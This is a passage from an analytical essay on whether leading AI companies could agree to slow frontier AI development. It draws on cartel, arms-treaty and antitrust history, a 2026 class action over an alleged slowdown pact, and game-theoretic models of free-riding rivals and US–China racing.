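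| 81 cartels caught since 1990 | 6 cartels | Action by antitrust authorities in almost 80% |

Cheating ends fewer cartels than the simple prisoner's dilemma would lead us to expect. But the count of cartels ended by antitrust action includes some whose members had quarreled. A company that reports its cartel to the authorities can receive a lower fine or none, so reporting is a way to defect. Shell reported a cartel of wax producers in March 2005, shortly after the members met and failed to agree on prices.

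Successful cartels worked hard to monitor their members. Some sold all their output through a joint agency, so no firm could secretly cut prices. Others sent their sales figures to a Swiss company called Fides, which passed on only the totals. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, members shared monthly sales figures, and a company that exceeded its quota had to buy acid the next year from one that had fallen short.

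A third of the 81 cartels had a compensation scheme of this kind, and Levenstein and Suslow found that those cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to fall apart on their own. This suggests that the price wars in Green and Porter's theory are a poor first resort, though it doesn't prove that retaliation destroys cartels, because a cartel that is already failing has more cheating to punish. AI developers could copy the milder method, compensation, by requiring a company that exceeds its limit on chip-hours to give up the excess, or somewhat more, in the next quarter.

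The survival figures are more encouraging for a short agreement than for a permanent one. More than 90% of the 81 cartels lasted longer than two years, which is the most extra time Amodei mentioned for safety work. However, prosecutors may never notice a cartel that fails within months, so the sample probably contains too few of these short-lived cartels.

Cartels also have an easier task than AI companies would. Restraint raises a cartel's profits as soon as prices go up, whereas slowing AI development would cost companies money at first, and its main benefit would be preventing a disaster. Rivals that manage to cooperate may also do so for a harmful purpose. In 1969, the US government accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

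### Battleships and biological weapons

Two arms agreements show that cooperation depends heavily on whether rivals can see the weapons they have agreed to limit. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their largest warships. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The first three scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships, and all five agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years.

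The treaty had no inspectors, but they were hardly needed to count battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that foreign officers and journalists could watch. If one country broke the treaty, the others would respond by building more ships themselves, and they could start before the new ship was ready to fight, so a large secret lead was unlikely.

The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number, so competition shifted to cruisers until the London treaty of 1930 limited those as well. Japan and Italy also built cruisers above the 10,000-ton limit. These smaller violations were harder to detect because foreigners could see that a ship existed but could not easily weigh it. A limit on chip-hours could fail in the same two ways, if developers competed through better algorithms, which the limit would not cover, or understated the chip-hours they used.

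Japan resented its smaller share and announced in 1934 that it would leave the agreement, and its limits expired at the end of 1936. The agreement had held down the number of battleships for about fourteen years. It ended openly, when Japan decided it could do better in an unrestricted race.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began to sign in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no routine inspections. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

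The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in an organisation that also made vaccines and other civilian products. The laboratories and fermenters used to make medicine look much like those used to make weapons.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped run it, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating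 too. In fact the United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969. Inspections might therefore have caught the Soviet violation and also removed one of the reasons for it.

### The cases side by side

The table applies the same six conditions to each case, with frontier AI in the last row. Several entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | Few members? | Visible conduct? | Does one member's accident hurt all? | Credible penalty? | Pace of change | Outside enforcer? | Result |
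|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Fairly few | Yes, to INPO | Yes | Yes | Slow | Yes, the NRC | Still running; safety improved |
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | No, up to about 180 | Hardly | Yes | No | Slow | Not for the codes | Members improved no faster than others |
| DNA moratorium | Fairly few laboratories | Yes, once published | Yes | Disapproval | Fast | No; the NIH came later | Held for seven months |
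| Cartels | Usually, 7 on average | Often, through shared sales data | No | In many cases | Mostly slow | No | Many fail early, others last for years |
| Naval treaty | Yes, five | Yes for numbers, less for size | No | Yes, rivals could build | Slow | No | Limited battleships until 1936 |
| Biological weapons ban | No, dozens | No | Sometimes | No | Moderate | Only a council with a Soviet veto | One member broke it in secret |
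| Frontier AI | Yes, at the frontier | Partly | Yes | Not yet | Fast | Not for pace | Open |

Success is most clearly linked to whether members could see what the others were doing. In the agreements that held, they could, even if only because they needed to publish their work or because a shipyard is too large to hide. Fear of a shared loss was not enough. Both the nuclear and the chemical companies knew that one accident could damage the whole industry, but only the nuclear operators accepted demanding inspections.

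It is harder to say how much each of the other conditions matters. Nuclear operators differed from chemical companies in how many there were, how strong their inspections and penalties were, and how much they competed, so comparing the two industries cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. King and Lenox therefore only hypothesize that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". The naval treaty and the longer-lived cartels show that rivals can sometimes keep an agreement without an outside enforcer. But navies could respond to a breach by building more ships, and a cartel member that keeps to the agreement earns more money every month.

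Famous cases are also a biased sample, which probably makes self-regulation look more successful than it has been. People remember Asilomar and INPO because they seemed to work, and few remember the voluntary schemes that failed. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it fundamentally flawed, after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to foresee the fall in house prices. US electric utilities adopted a voluntary plan for managing toxic coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

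AI development also moves faster than the nuclear industry. INPO warned about Peach Bottom 14 months before the shutdown, a delay that mattered less in an industry where plants run for decades. An AI developer could produce several generations of models in that time, even under the waiting period Amodei has proposed.

The most serious difference is what a defector could win. A utility that neglected safety could not take over the country's electricity supply, and a cartel member that cut its prices usually gained some sales until the others responded. Biologists did compete for a prize that went mainly to whoever was first, but they had many discoveries to make, and a laboratory that lost one race could keep working. If one AI developer could gain a lasting lead by breaking an agreement, none of these cases shows that equally strong inspections and penalties would stop it. The naval treaty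 comes closest, since a much stronger fleet could decide a war. Its members accepted limits while breaking them would have brought no quick advantage, and Japan left once it would no longer accept being the weaker power.

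## When competition law lets rivals slow down together

Companies that agree to slow down may break competition law, which exists to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. In the United States, where it is called antitrust law, the central rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Both the government and customers can sue under it, and customers may claim three times their loss.

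### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 applies only if at least two separate companies have agreed on something. They don't have to sign a document, because a court can infer a commitment to a common plan from their words and conduct. But a company that independently decides to slow down has not made an agreement, even if it does so after seeing a rival slow down. Anthropic's six-week training delay therefore raises little concern if the company decided on it alone. Two developers could even play tit for tat without an agreement, by watching each other's releases.

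Offers to act together are riskier. In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled against a cinema chain that had sent eight film distributors a letter, addressed to all of them by name, asking them to require minimum ticket prices. The government did not have to prove that the distributors had spoken to one another. It was enough that each went along with the invitation knowing that the others had received it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, accused the coupon publisher Valassis of inviting collusion by telling investment analysts how it would price if its only rival cooperated. A public promise to pause if rivals pause has a similar structure, although the companies in these cases wanted higher prices, not more safety.

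Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal per se. The plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the defendants cannot justify it. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a formal pause could fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. To prove that an agreement exists, a plaintiff would use the same features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties. The law firm Holland & Knight adds that a promise to slow down together looks much worse to a court than a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets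 its own timetable.

A court might not treat a pact to slow down as illegal per se. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's condemnation of output limits in a 1984 case about televised college football, but the Court applied the rule of reason there because a sports league cannot exist without some agreements between its teams. To get the same treatment, AI developers would have to explain why their market needs a pact when it has worked without one.

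### Why safety is a weak defence

Even under the rule of reason, the companies could not defend an agreement to slow down by arguing that slower development is safer. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethics code that stopped engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A defendant may argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is harmful, and any exceptions have to come from Congress.

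The court reasoned that when buyers can choose freely, competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety. That reasoning is weaker for a disaster that mostly harms people who didn't buy the product. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a test. But the engineers had also cited the safety of the public, not just of their clients, and they lost. A company's lawyers would take a considerable risk by relying on a court to treat such a pause differently.

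### When carmakers agreed on the pace of innovation

The US government has already accused an industry of agreeing to slow a technology. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete over devices that reduce air pollution. They had allegedly shared their patents free of charge, agreed not to seek publicity for a device ahead of one another, and installed new devices only on dates they all accepted.

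According to the complaint, the companies could have fitted their 1962 models nationwide with a device that captures crankcase fumes, but agreed to wait until 1963. In 1964 they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from outside manufacturers, and under state law this approval made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then found that they could have their own controls ready in time.

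The case ended that autumn in a settlement, without a trial or any admission of guilt. The companies promised to license their existing patents free of charge and not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls. Because no court decided whether they had broken the law, the case is not a precedent. But it shows that the government may treat an agreement on the timing of innovation as a conspiracy even without price-fixing.

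The carmakers allegedly delayed a technology that protected the public, while AI companies would delay one that may endanger it. But the carmakers also claimed that their cooperation served the public, because sharing patents would spread good devices faster. Outsiders could judge that claim only because independent manufacturers had devices of their own.

### From threat reports to a joint speed limit

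Antitrust risk increases as companies move from exchanging technical facts to restricting what each may develop or sell. The table is a rough guide, because courts look closely at the details of each arrangement.

| Conduct | Likely legal treatment | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Generally accepted | Adding prices, costs or release plans |
| Joint tests | Rule of reason | Revealing rivals' unreleased products |
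| Common safety standards | Rule of reason | A standard designed to exclude competitors |
| A common release trigger | Uncertain | One company's failed test stopping another's product |
| A joint limit on capability growth | Possibly illegal per se | The limit is itself the main problem |

Companies can rely on a 2014 statement by the FTC and the Justice Department that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement covers technical material such as attack signatures and defensive measures. It would extend naturally to flaws in AI models, but not to talks about release dates, training investment or the pace of development.

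Companies can use safety standards to hold back competitors. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, learned that a fire-safety association might approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approval, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that one of the steel companies could be liable. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* raises the same worry about AI, since a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

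A common release trigger is easier to defend if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead still sees a risk in this arrangement, because a failed test at one company would hold back the others' products.

The legal risk of cooperating is generally greater when a company would lose more if its rivals did not reciprocate. A company loses little by sharing a threat report, and doing so is usually lawful. A joint limit on the pace of development carries the greatest legal risk, although it is where companies most need a binding agreement.

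### How the government could reduce the risk

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects companies that do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the FTC and the Justice Department within 90 days of signing, anyone who wins an antitrust suit over the notified activities can recover only actual damages, not triple damages. A joint laboratory that tests models for dangerous capabilities could probably qualify.

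The act probably would not protect a pact to slow down. Its protection generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' other research, except where the restriction is needed to protect proprietary information. Companies could therefore use the act to study safety together, but not to limit the capabilities research that each does separately. Holland & Knight accordingly describes the protection as only partial.

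Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. A favourable letter would reassure them about the department, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Courts may find such guidance persuasive but aren't bound by it, according to Mondaq.

The agencies currently have no general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew the old ones in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, according to AI Central. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were still working on the replacement. Under the old guidelines, from 2000, they normally did not challenge a collaboration if its members had at most 20 percent of the market, or if at least three independent research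 efforts competed with theirs. A pact among all the leading AI developers would have met neither test.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they make voluntary agreements for national defence at the government's invitation. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. The government used this procedure for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. It has not used it to slow an industry down, so using it to slow AI development would stretch the procedure.

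Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required every developer to stop at a specified capability threshold, companies would be obeying the law and would not need to agree with one another. Informal encouragement from officials does not offer the same protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not give the oil companies involved immunity. The voluntary White House accord would therefore give little legal protection to companies that added a pace limit of their own.

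### The European exception

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that limit technical development as well as those that fix prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler, which had reported the agreement, paid no fine.

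Article 101(3) allows a restrictive agreement if the companies can show that it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable.
- Competition survives for a substantial part of the products.

In 2000 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop making or importing their least efficient models. It counted the benefit to the environment as well as buyers' lower electricity bills, and estimated that society would gain more than seven times what buyers would pay in higher prices. US law since the engineers' case leaves much less room for such a calculation. To use the exception, AI companies would have to show that no milder restriction would work, and estimating the value of preventing a disaster is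 much harder than measuring electricity use.

### The lawsuit over pacing

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed his plan for pacing AI development, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent subscribers nationwide. Their suit, Buist v. Anthropic, alleges that the four companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want treble damages and an injunction (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

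The plaintiffs' evidence consists of public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, and CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted it the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* adds that they trace the alleged coordination to July, after the leading AI labs signed a statement admitting "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

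The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. Three days after the essay, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this as proof that the companies went ahead anyway.

The 1939 cinema case helps the plaintiffs because it shows that an open invitation can lead to an illegal agreement without any private meeting. But the distributors in that case received a specific proposal and changed their contracts to match it. Altman and Musk endorsed a goal, and nobody has made public a limit that the four companies accepted. Lehane's statement shows that three of them cooperated on safety, and many forms of such cooperation are lawful.

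The plaintiffs claim that subscribers get less for their money when models improve more slowly. To prove this harm, they would have to show how good the products would have been without the alleged agreement. That will be difficult, since Google and Anthropic kept releasing frontier models during the autumn.

Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a slowdown reduced the value of six months' service by 10 percent. Their loss would be $120 million, and treble damages would be $360 million. Each defendant can be liable for the full amount and cannot force the others to contribute. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, $360 million is less than 1 percent of revenue. An injunction against coordinating could matter more than the damages to companies that want to slow down.

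The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it separate, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not establish that the companies made an agreement or that one would be illegal.

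The companies face the opposite demand in another court. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* describes a November suit in which four nonprofits asked a California state court to stop five AI companies from developing or releasing new models. If a judge ordered all five to stop, they could comply without making an agreement with one another.

### Do the companies need an exemption?

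In September Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors. He described his suspicion as a personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate safety work, but offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern.

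Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin giving the public confidence in its safety. Lehane likewise thought the three companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety. Both are probably right about threat reports and joint tests. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Amodei's plan also includes common limits on pace, and his request for legal protection is easier to justify for those limits.

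### Protection for the public or for incumbents?

Ferguson's suspicion has support outside the government. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the commentator Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators can stay independent without government enforcement. Supervisors inside banks are effective, he writes, because the law requires them and backs them with large fines.

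The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among the companies, which they say "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept that AI may be dangerous, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

Two former enforcers also see no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argues that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says AI firms don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. These arguments are good for faults a company can fix in its own product, but less convincing if the danger comes from the race itself, which one company cannot stop alone. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the industry's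 most valuable safety measure, and wants a narrow exception with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts the question. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the developers had shown that their incentives don't protect the public. Another warned that if agencies could weigh safety against competition, they would soon be weighing other social goals too. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not say how many experts held each view, so its summary is better evidence of what the experts argued than of how widely each view was held.

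Depending on its terms, a pact could protect incumbents as well as the public. Expensive audits that apply to every developer favour large companies, which can afford them. A limit that applies only to the most advanced models favours smaller competitors by giving them time to catch up. But a joint slowdown could also save the leaders billions in training costs while customers keep paying the same price. Requiring them to spend those savings on safety would make the arrangement less attractive as a cartel.

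### What legal risk does to trust

Legal risk makes joint restraint less valuable. In the stag hunt with a disaster loss of 3 whenever anyone races, each company gets 3 from joint restraint and 2 from racing alone, so it needs to be 50 percent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If an agreement has an expected legal cost of 0.5 for each company, incurred only when both hold back, the required confidence rises to two thirds. If the cost exceeds 1, racing alone is better for each company than joint restraint, and the companies are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

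A company's lawyer may forbid a lawful conversation with rivals for fear of years of litigation. That silence can do damage, because each company must then infer its rivals' intentions from product releases, hiring and rumours. A rival that delays a model may be showing restraint or may have had a technical problem, and one that buys more chips may want them for safety research or for a larger training run.

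In the earlier pacing example, the leader slowed down only if it thought the follower was at least about 17 percent likely to cooperate. If a frank conversation would raise that estimate from 10 to 30 percent, forbidding it leads to a race that neither company wanted. Talking helps less in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company does better by racing even if it trusts the other to slow down.

Companies can convey some of the same information without negotiating. Each can decide its own pace, publish what it has done and let an evaluator confirm it, without asking for anything in return. Reporting past conduct is safer for a company than announcing what it will do if its rivals respond, but rivals learn less from it about what the company will do next. Companies can also petition the government together, and US law generally protects such petitions even when the companies hope to gain from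 the result. If officials responded by convening talks with a fixed agenda and a written record, rivals could learn whether they share a concern before anyone had to agree on a limit.

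## Rivals who stay outside the agreement

Even a lawful agreement on pace binds only the companies that join it. The others can take customers from the slower members and catch up with them, and they still benefit if the members' restraint makes a disaster less likely.

### Why each added rival makes restraint harder

Suppose n equally large companies share a profit of 1 per round while all of them hold back. If one races, it takes the whole profit for one round, and competition then reduces everyone's profit to zero. Each company earns 1/n per round by holding back, so grim trigger deters racing only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. In a larger group, a defector gives up a smaller share of the joint profit and has more rivals to take customers from.

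| Companies | Lowest δ that deters racing | Pairs that must watch each other | Chance that all comply for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 10 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 45 | 60% |

The last column assumes that each company independently has a 95 percent chance of complying. A shared evaluator would simplify monitoring because it would need access to ten companies, while mutual monitoring would involve 45 pairs. The evaluator would still have to check all ten companies for defection.

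Roussel and colleagues think that a moratorium on superintelligence would be less likely to be in each state's interest if there were more states. Their model has only two states, so this is a conjecture based on *Racing to the Precipice*, in which adding teams usually increases the danger but sometimes reduces it.

### Why large coalitions tend to achieve little

The economist Scott Barrett studied the free-rider problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No court can force a country to sign a pollution treaty or stay in it, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that such treaties attract many members only when cooperation would add little to what countries do anyway.

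A simplified version with ten companies shows why. Restraint costs a company 10 and brings a benefit b to every company, including itself.

| | b = 4 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain for each company if all ten hold back | 30 | 2 |
| Members of the self-enforcing agreement | 3 | 9 |
| Gain for each member | 2 | 0.8 |
| Gain for each outsider | 12 | 10.8 |
| Total gain, out of the possible total | 90 of 300 | 18 of 20 |

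When each company that holds back gives every company a benefit of 4 (b = 4), three companies are the smallest group that gains by holding back. Each receives a benefit of 12 and gives up 10, for a net gain of 2. If one left, the other two would lose by continuing and would stop, so the company that left would lose its gain too. A fourth company would gain a net 6 by joining but 12 by staying out. An agreement among all ten would fall apart, because a company that left would gain 36 instead of 30 while the other nine kept holding back.

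AI developers have an even stronger reason to stay out of an agreement than countries have to stay out of one on pollution, because an outside developer also wins business from the members. The members' restraint may achieve less, too. When some countries cut pollution, the air gets cleaner even if others don't, but a single outside developer that builds a dangerous system could undo everything the members gained by waiting.

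### Penalties for staying out

When b is 4, a company that stays out saves the cost of 10 and forgoes 4, so it is better off by 6 however many others have joined. A penalty of more than 6 would bring everyone in. If the penalty is lost trade, it grows with the number of members. If an outsider loses 1 for each member that refuses to deal with it, then once seven companies have joined, the other three do better by joining as well. Getting to seven is difficult, which is why such agreements often take effect only after a minimum number have signed.

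In a 1997 article, Barrett showed that a credible threat of trade sanctions can sustain full cooperation. The standard example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and eventually every country joined.

For AI, the obvious things to withhold are advanced chips, rented computing power and access to customers. Companies that organised a boycott would risk breaking antitrust law, so governments would probably have to impose the restrictions. The United States already limits which chips China can buy. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the best that Chinese buyers can get with a licence. In November the Commerce Department moved to restrict their use of advanced chips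 in data centres abroad.

U.S. chip export controls apply whether or not China shows restraint. They may slow China down, but they give it no reason to join an agreement unless the United States offers to relax them in return, though relaxing them would also help it catch up. The threat of keeping the controls weakens as China finds substitutes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200 chips while trying to build its own chip industry.

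### A lead is a limited budget

Members that are ahead of the outsiders can slow down for a while without being overtaken. Suppose they lead by four months and the outsiders keep advancing at full speed. If the members go at half speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes after eight months. In general, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − v) months, where v is the members' speed as a share of full speed.

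| Members' speed | Months until outsiders catch up | Months of normal progress members make | Extra months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Half | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Three quarters | 16 | 12 | 4 |

The last column is the same in every row. A four-month lead gives the members four extra months for safety work, and they can choose only whether to take them all at once or spread them out. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, far more than such a lead allows.

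Members gain more time if outsiders slow down too. At half speed, members with a four-month lead could gain a full extra year before being caught only if outsiders fell to two thirds of their former speed. That might happen without an agreement if outsiders depend on copying the leaders' releases, or if chip controls work. Amodei wants to keep the controls, and his claim that the United States can pace development without losing its lead depends partly on them. Outsiders could also speed up, for example if investors and researchers leave the slower companies. At one and a quarter times their former speed, outsiders would catch the half-speed members in a little over five months.

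Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a healthy lead so that it could later "cash in" part of it to get safety right. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that this assumes China would not start a war to prevent American dominance, and that Washington would choose to use the lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. Trying to build the lead may also eliminate it, if the effort persuades the rival to race.

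### How far behind are the outsiders?

Alberto considers China too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that Chinese models are just as capable by some measures, so the size of any gap depends largely on what is being compared.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index and measures how long other models take to match the best score. Two of its estimates appear below, along with two narrower judgements.

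| Estimated lag | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 3 months on average | Time for open-weight models, which anyone can download, to match the best model on the index (October 2025) |
| 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Time for Chinese models to match the best American one on the index since 2023 (January 2026) |
| 4 months | Time from the release of OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek's comparable model |
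| "Probably many years" | Bessent's view of how far China trails in making chips |

The Epoch figures cover different groups of developers, since some open-weight models are American. Members with a seven-month lead could go at half speed for 14 months before rivals outside the agreement caught up, while members with a three-month lead could do so for only six months.

None of these figures is a safe basis for setting the length of a slowdown now. Epoch's estimates predate the acceleration that Amodei says began in the summer of 2026. They also compare only released models, so they miss any stronger system that a leader or follower keeps for internal use. The lag in chipmaking could make it hard for a follower to keep up if progress requires much more computing power, but it matters less for how soon the follower can copy today's models.

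A follower may also be copying the leader instead of advancing at its own pace. KPBS reported that in September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use distillation.

### What leaders, followers and new entrants want

Whether a company would accept an agreement depends on its position and on the kind of limit.

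| Limit | Leader | Close follower | Distant entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stops where they are | Keeps its lead without paying to extend it | Loses its chance to overtake | Cannot offer a competitive product |
| Everyone advances at the same reduced speed | Keeps its lead | Keeps its place | Stays far behind |
| Nobody passes a capability ceiling | Loses its lead as others reach the ceiling | Draws level soon | Gains time to catch up |

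The leader gains most from a freeze and has most to lose from a ceiling. A close follower will probably refuse a freeze, especially if it expects to overtake soon, but a ceiling may suit it. A distant entrant has the least reason to accept a freeze. It may also see little danger in its own work, since its models are weaker than those already on sale. Exempting it does little harm at first, but the exemption has to end before the entrant gets near the frontier. If a distant entrant publishes its model's weights, other developers can build on them and nobody can recall them.

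An agreement could compensate a follower for staying behind with a share of the leader's revenue, access to its models or safety research, or permission to close part of the gap. The Montreal Protocol combined its trade restrictions with help of this kind. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund financed by richer members paid for much of their switch to other chemicals. Without such help, followers can come to resent a fixed ranking, as Japan did before it left the naval treaties.

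Compensating the follower has its own risks. The follower can use the chips or model access it receives to race, and if the leader wins, nobody may be able to make it share its later profits.

### Would China keep racing if America slowed down?

The most influential argument against an American slowdown is that China would not follow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say it rests on four assumptions: developers can build AGI soon, controlling AGI would let one state dominate the others, a country's security depends on who gets that power, and some rival is racing for it or will be. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress accordingly recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

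If all four assumptions are true, stopping alone could be very dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a state should race if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless. They deny that such certainty is realistic, and argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. A state that believes a race is inevitable can therefore cause one by acting on that belief.

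They also doubt that the winner would dominate. A small lead may not be enough for military superiority, and a large one is hard to keep when a capable state can steal a model. Both points weaken the case for racing. But if rivals can steal the newest model, members that use their lead to slow down may also have less time than published estimates of the lag suggest.

Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organisations linked to the United States had constructed almost all of the race narrative. However, Roussel and colleagues mention that the chief executive of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.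 A government could also conceal a programme, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Overall, the evidence is good reason to doubt that China will race regardless of what happens, but it doesn't show that China would accept a limit.

In their last payoff matrix, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise R from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and leave T at 3. This makes the game a stag hunt and removes the tie between T and R that made their earlier result fragile. But the change assumes that cooperation would work, and they concede that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement on major powers.

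### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues calculate how much two states must fear a catastrophe before each would pause. Winning the race safely is worth 1, and losing it to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by C. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

The table's values come from their formulas, assuming the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a lead matters a good deal (σ = 0.1). Each entry is the lowest C at which a state does better by pausing.

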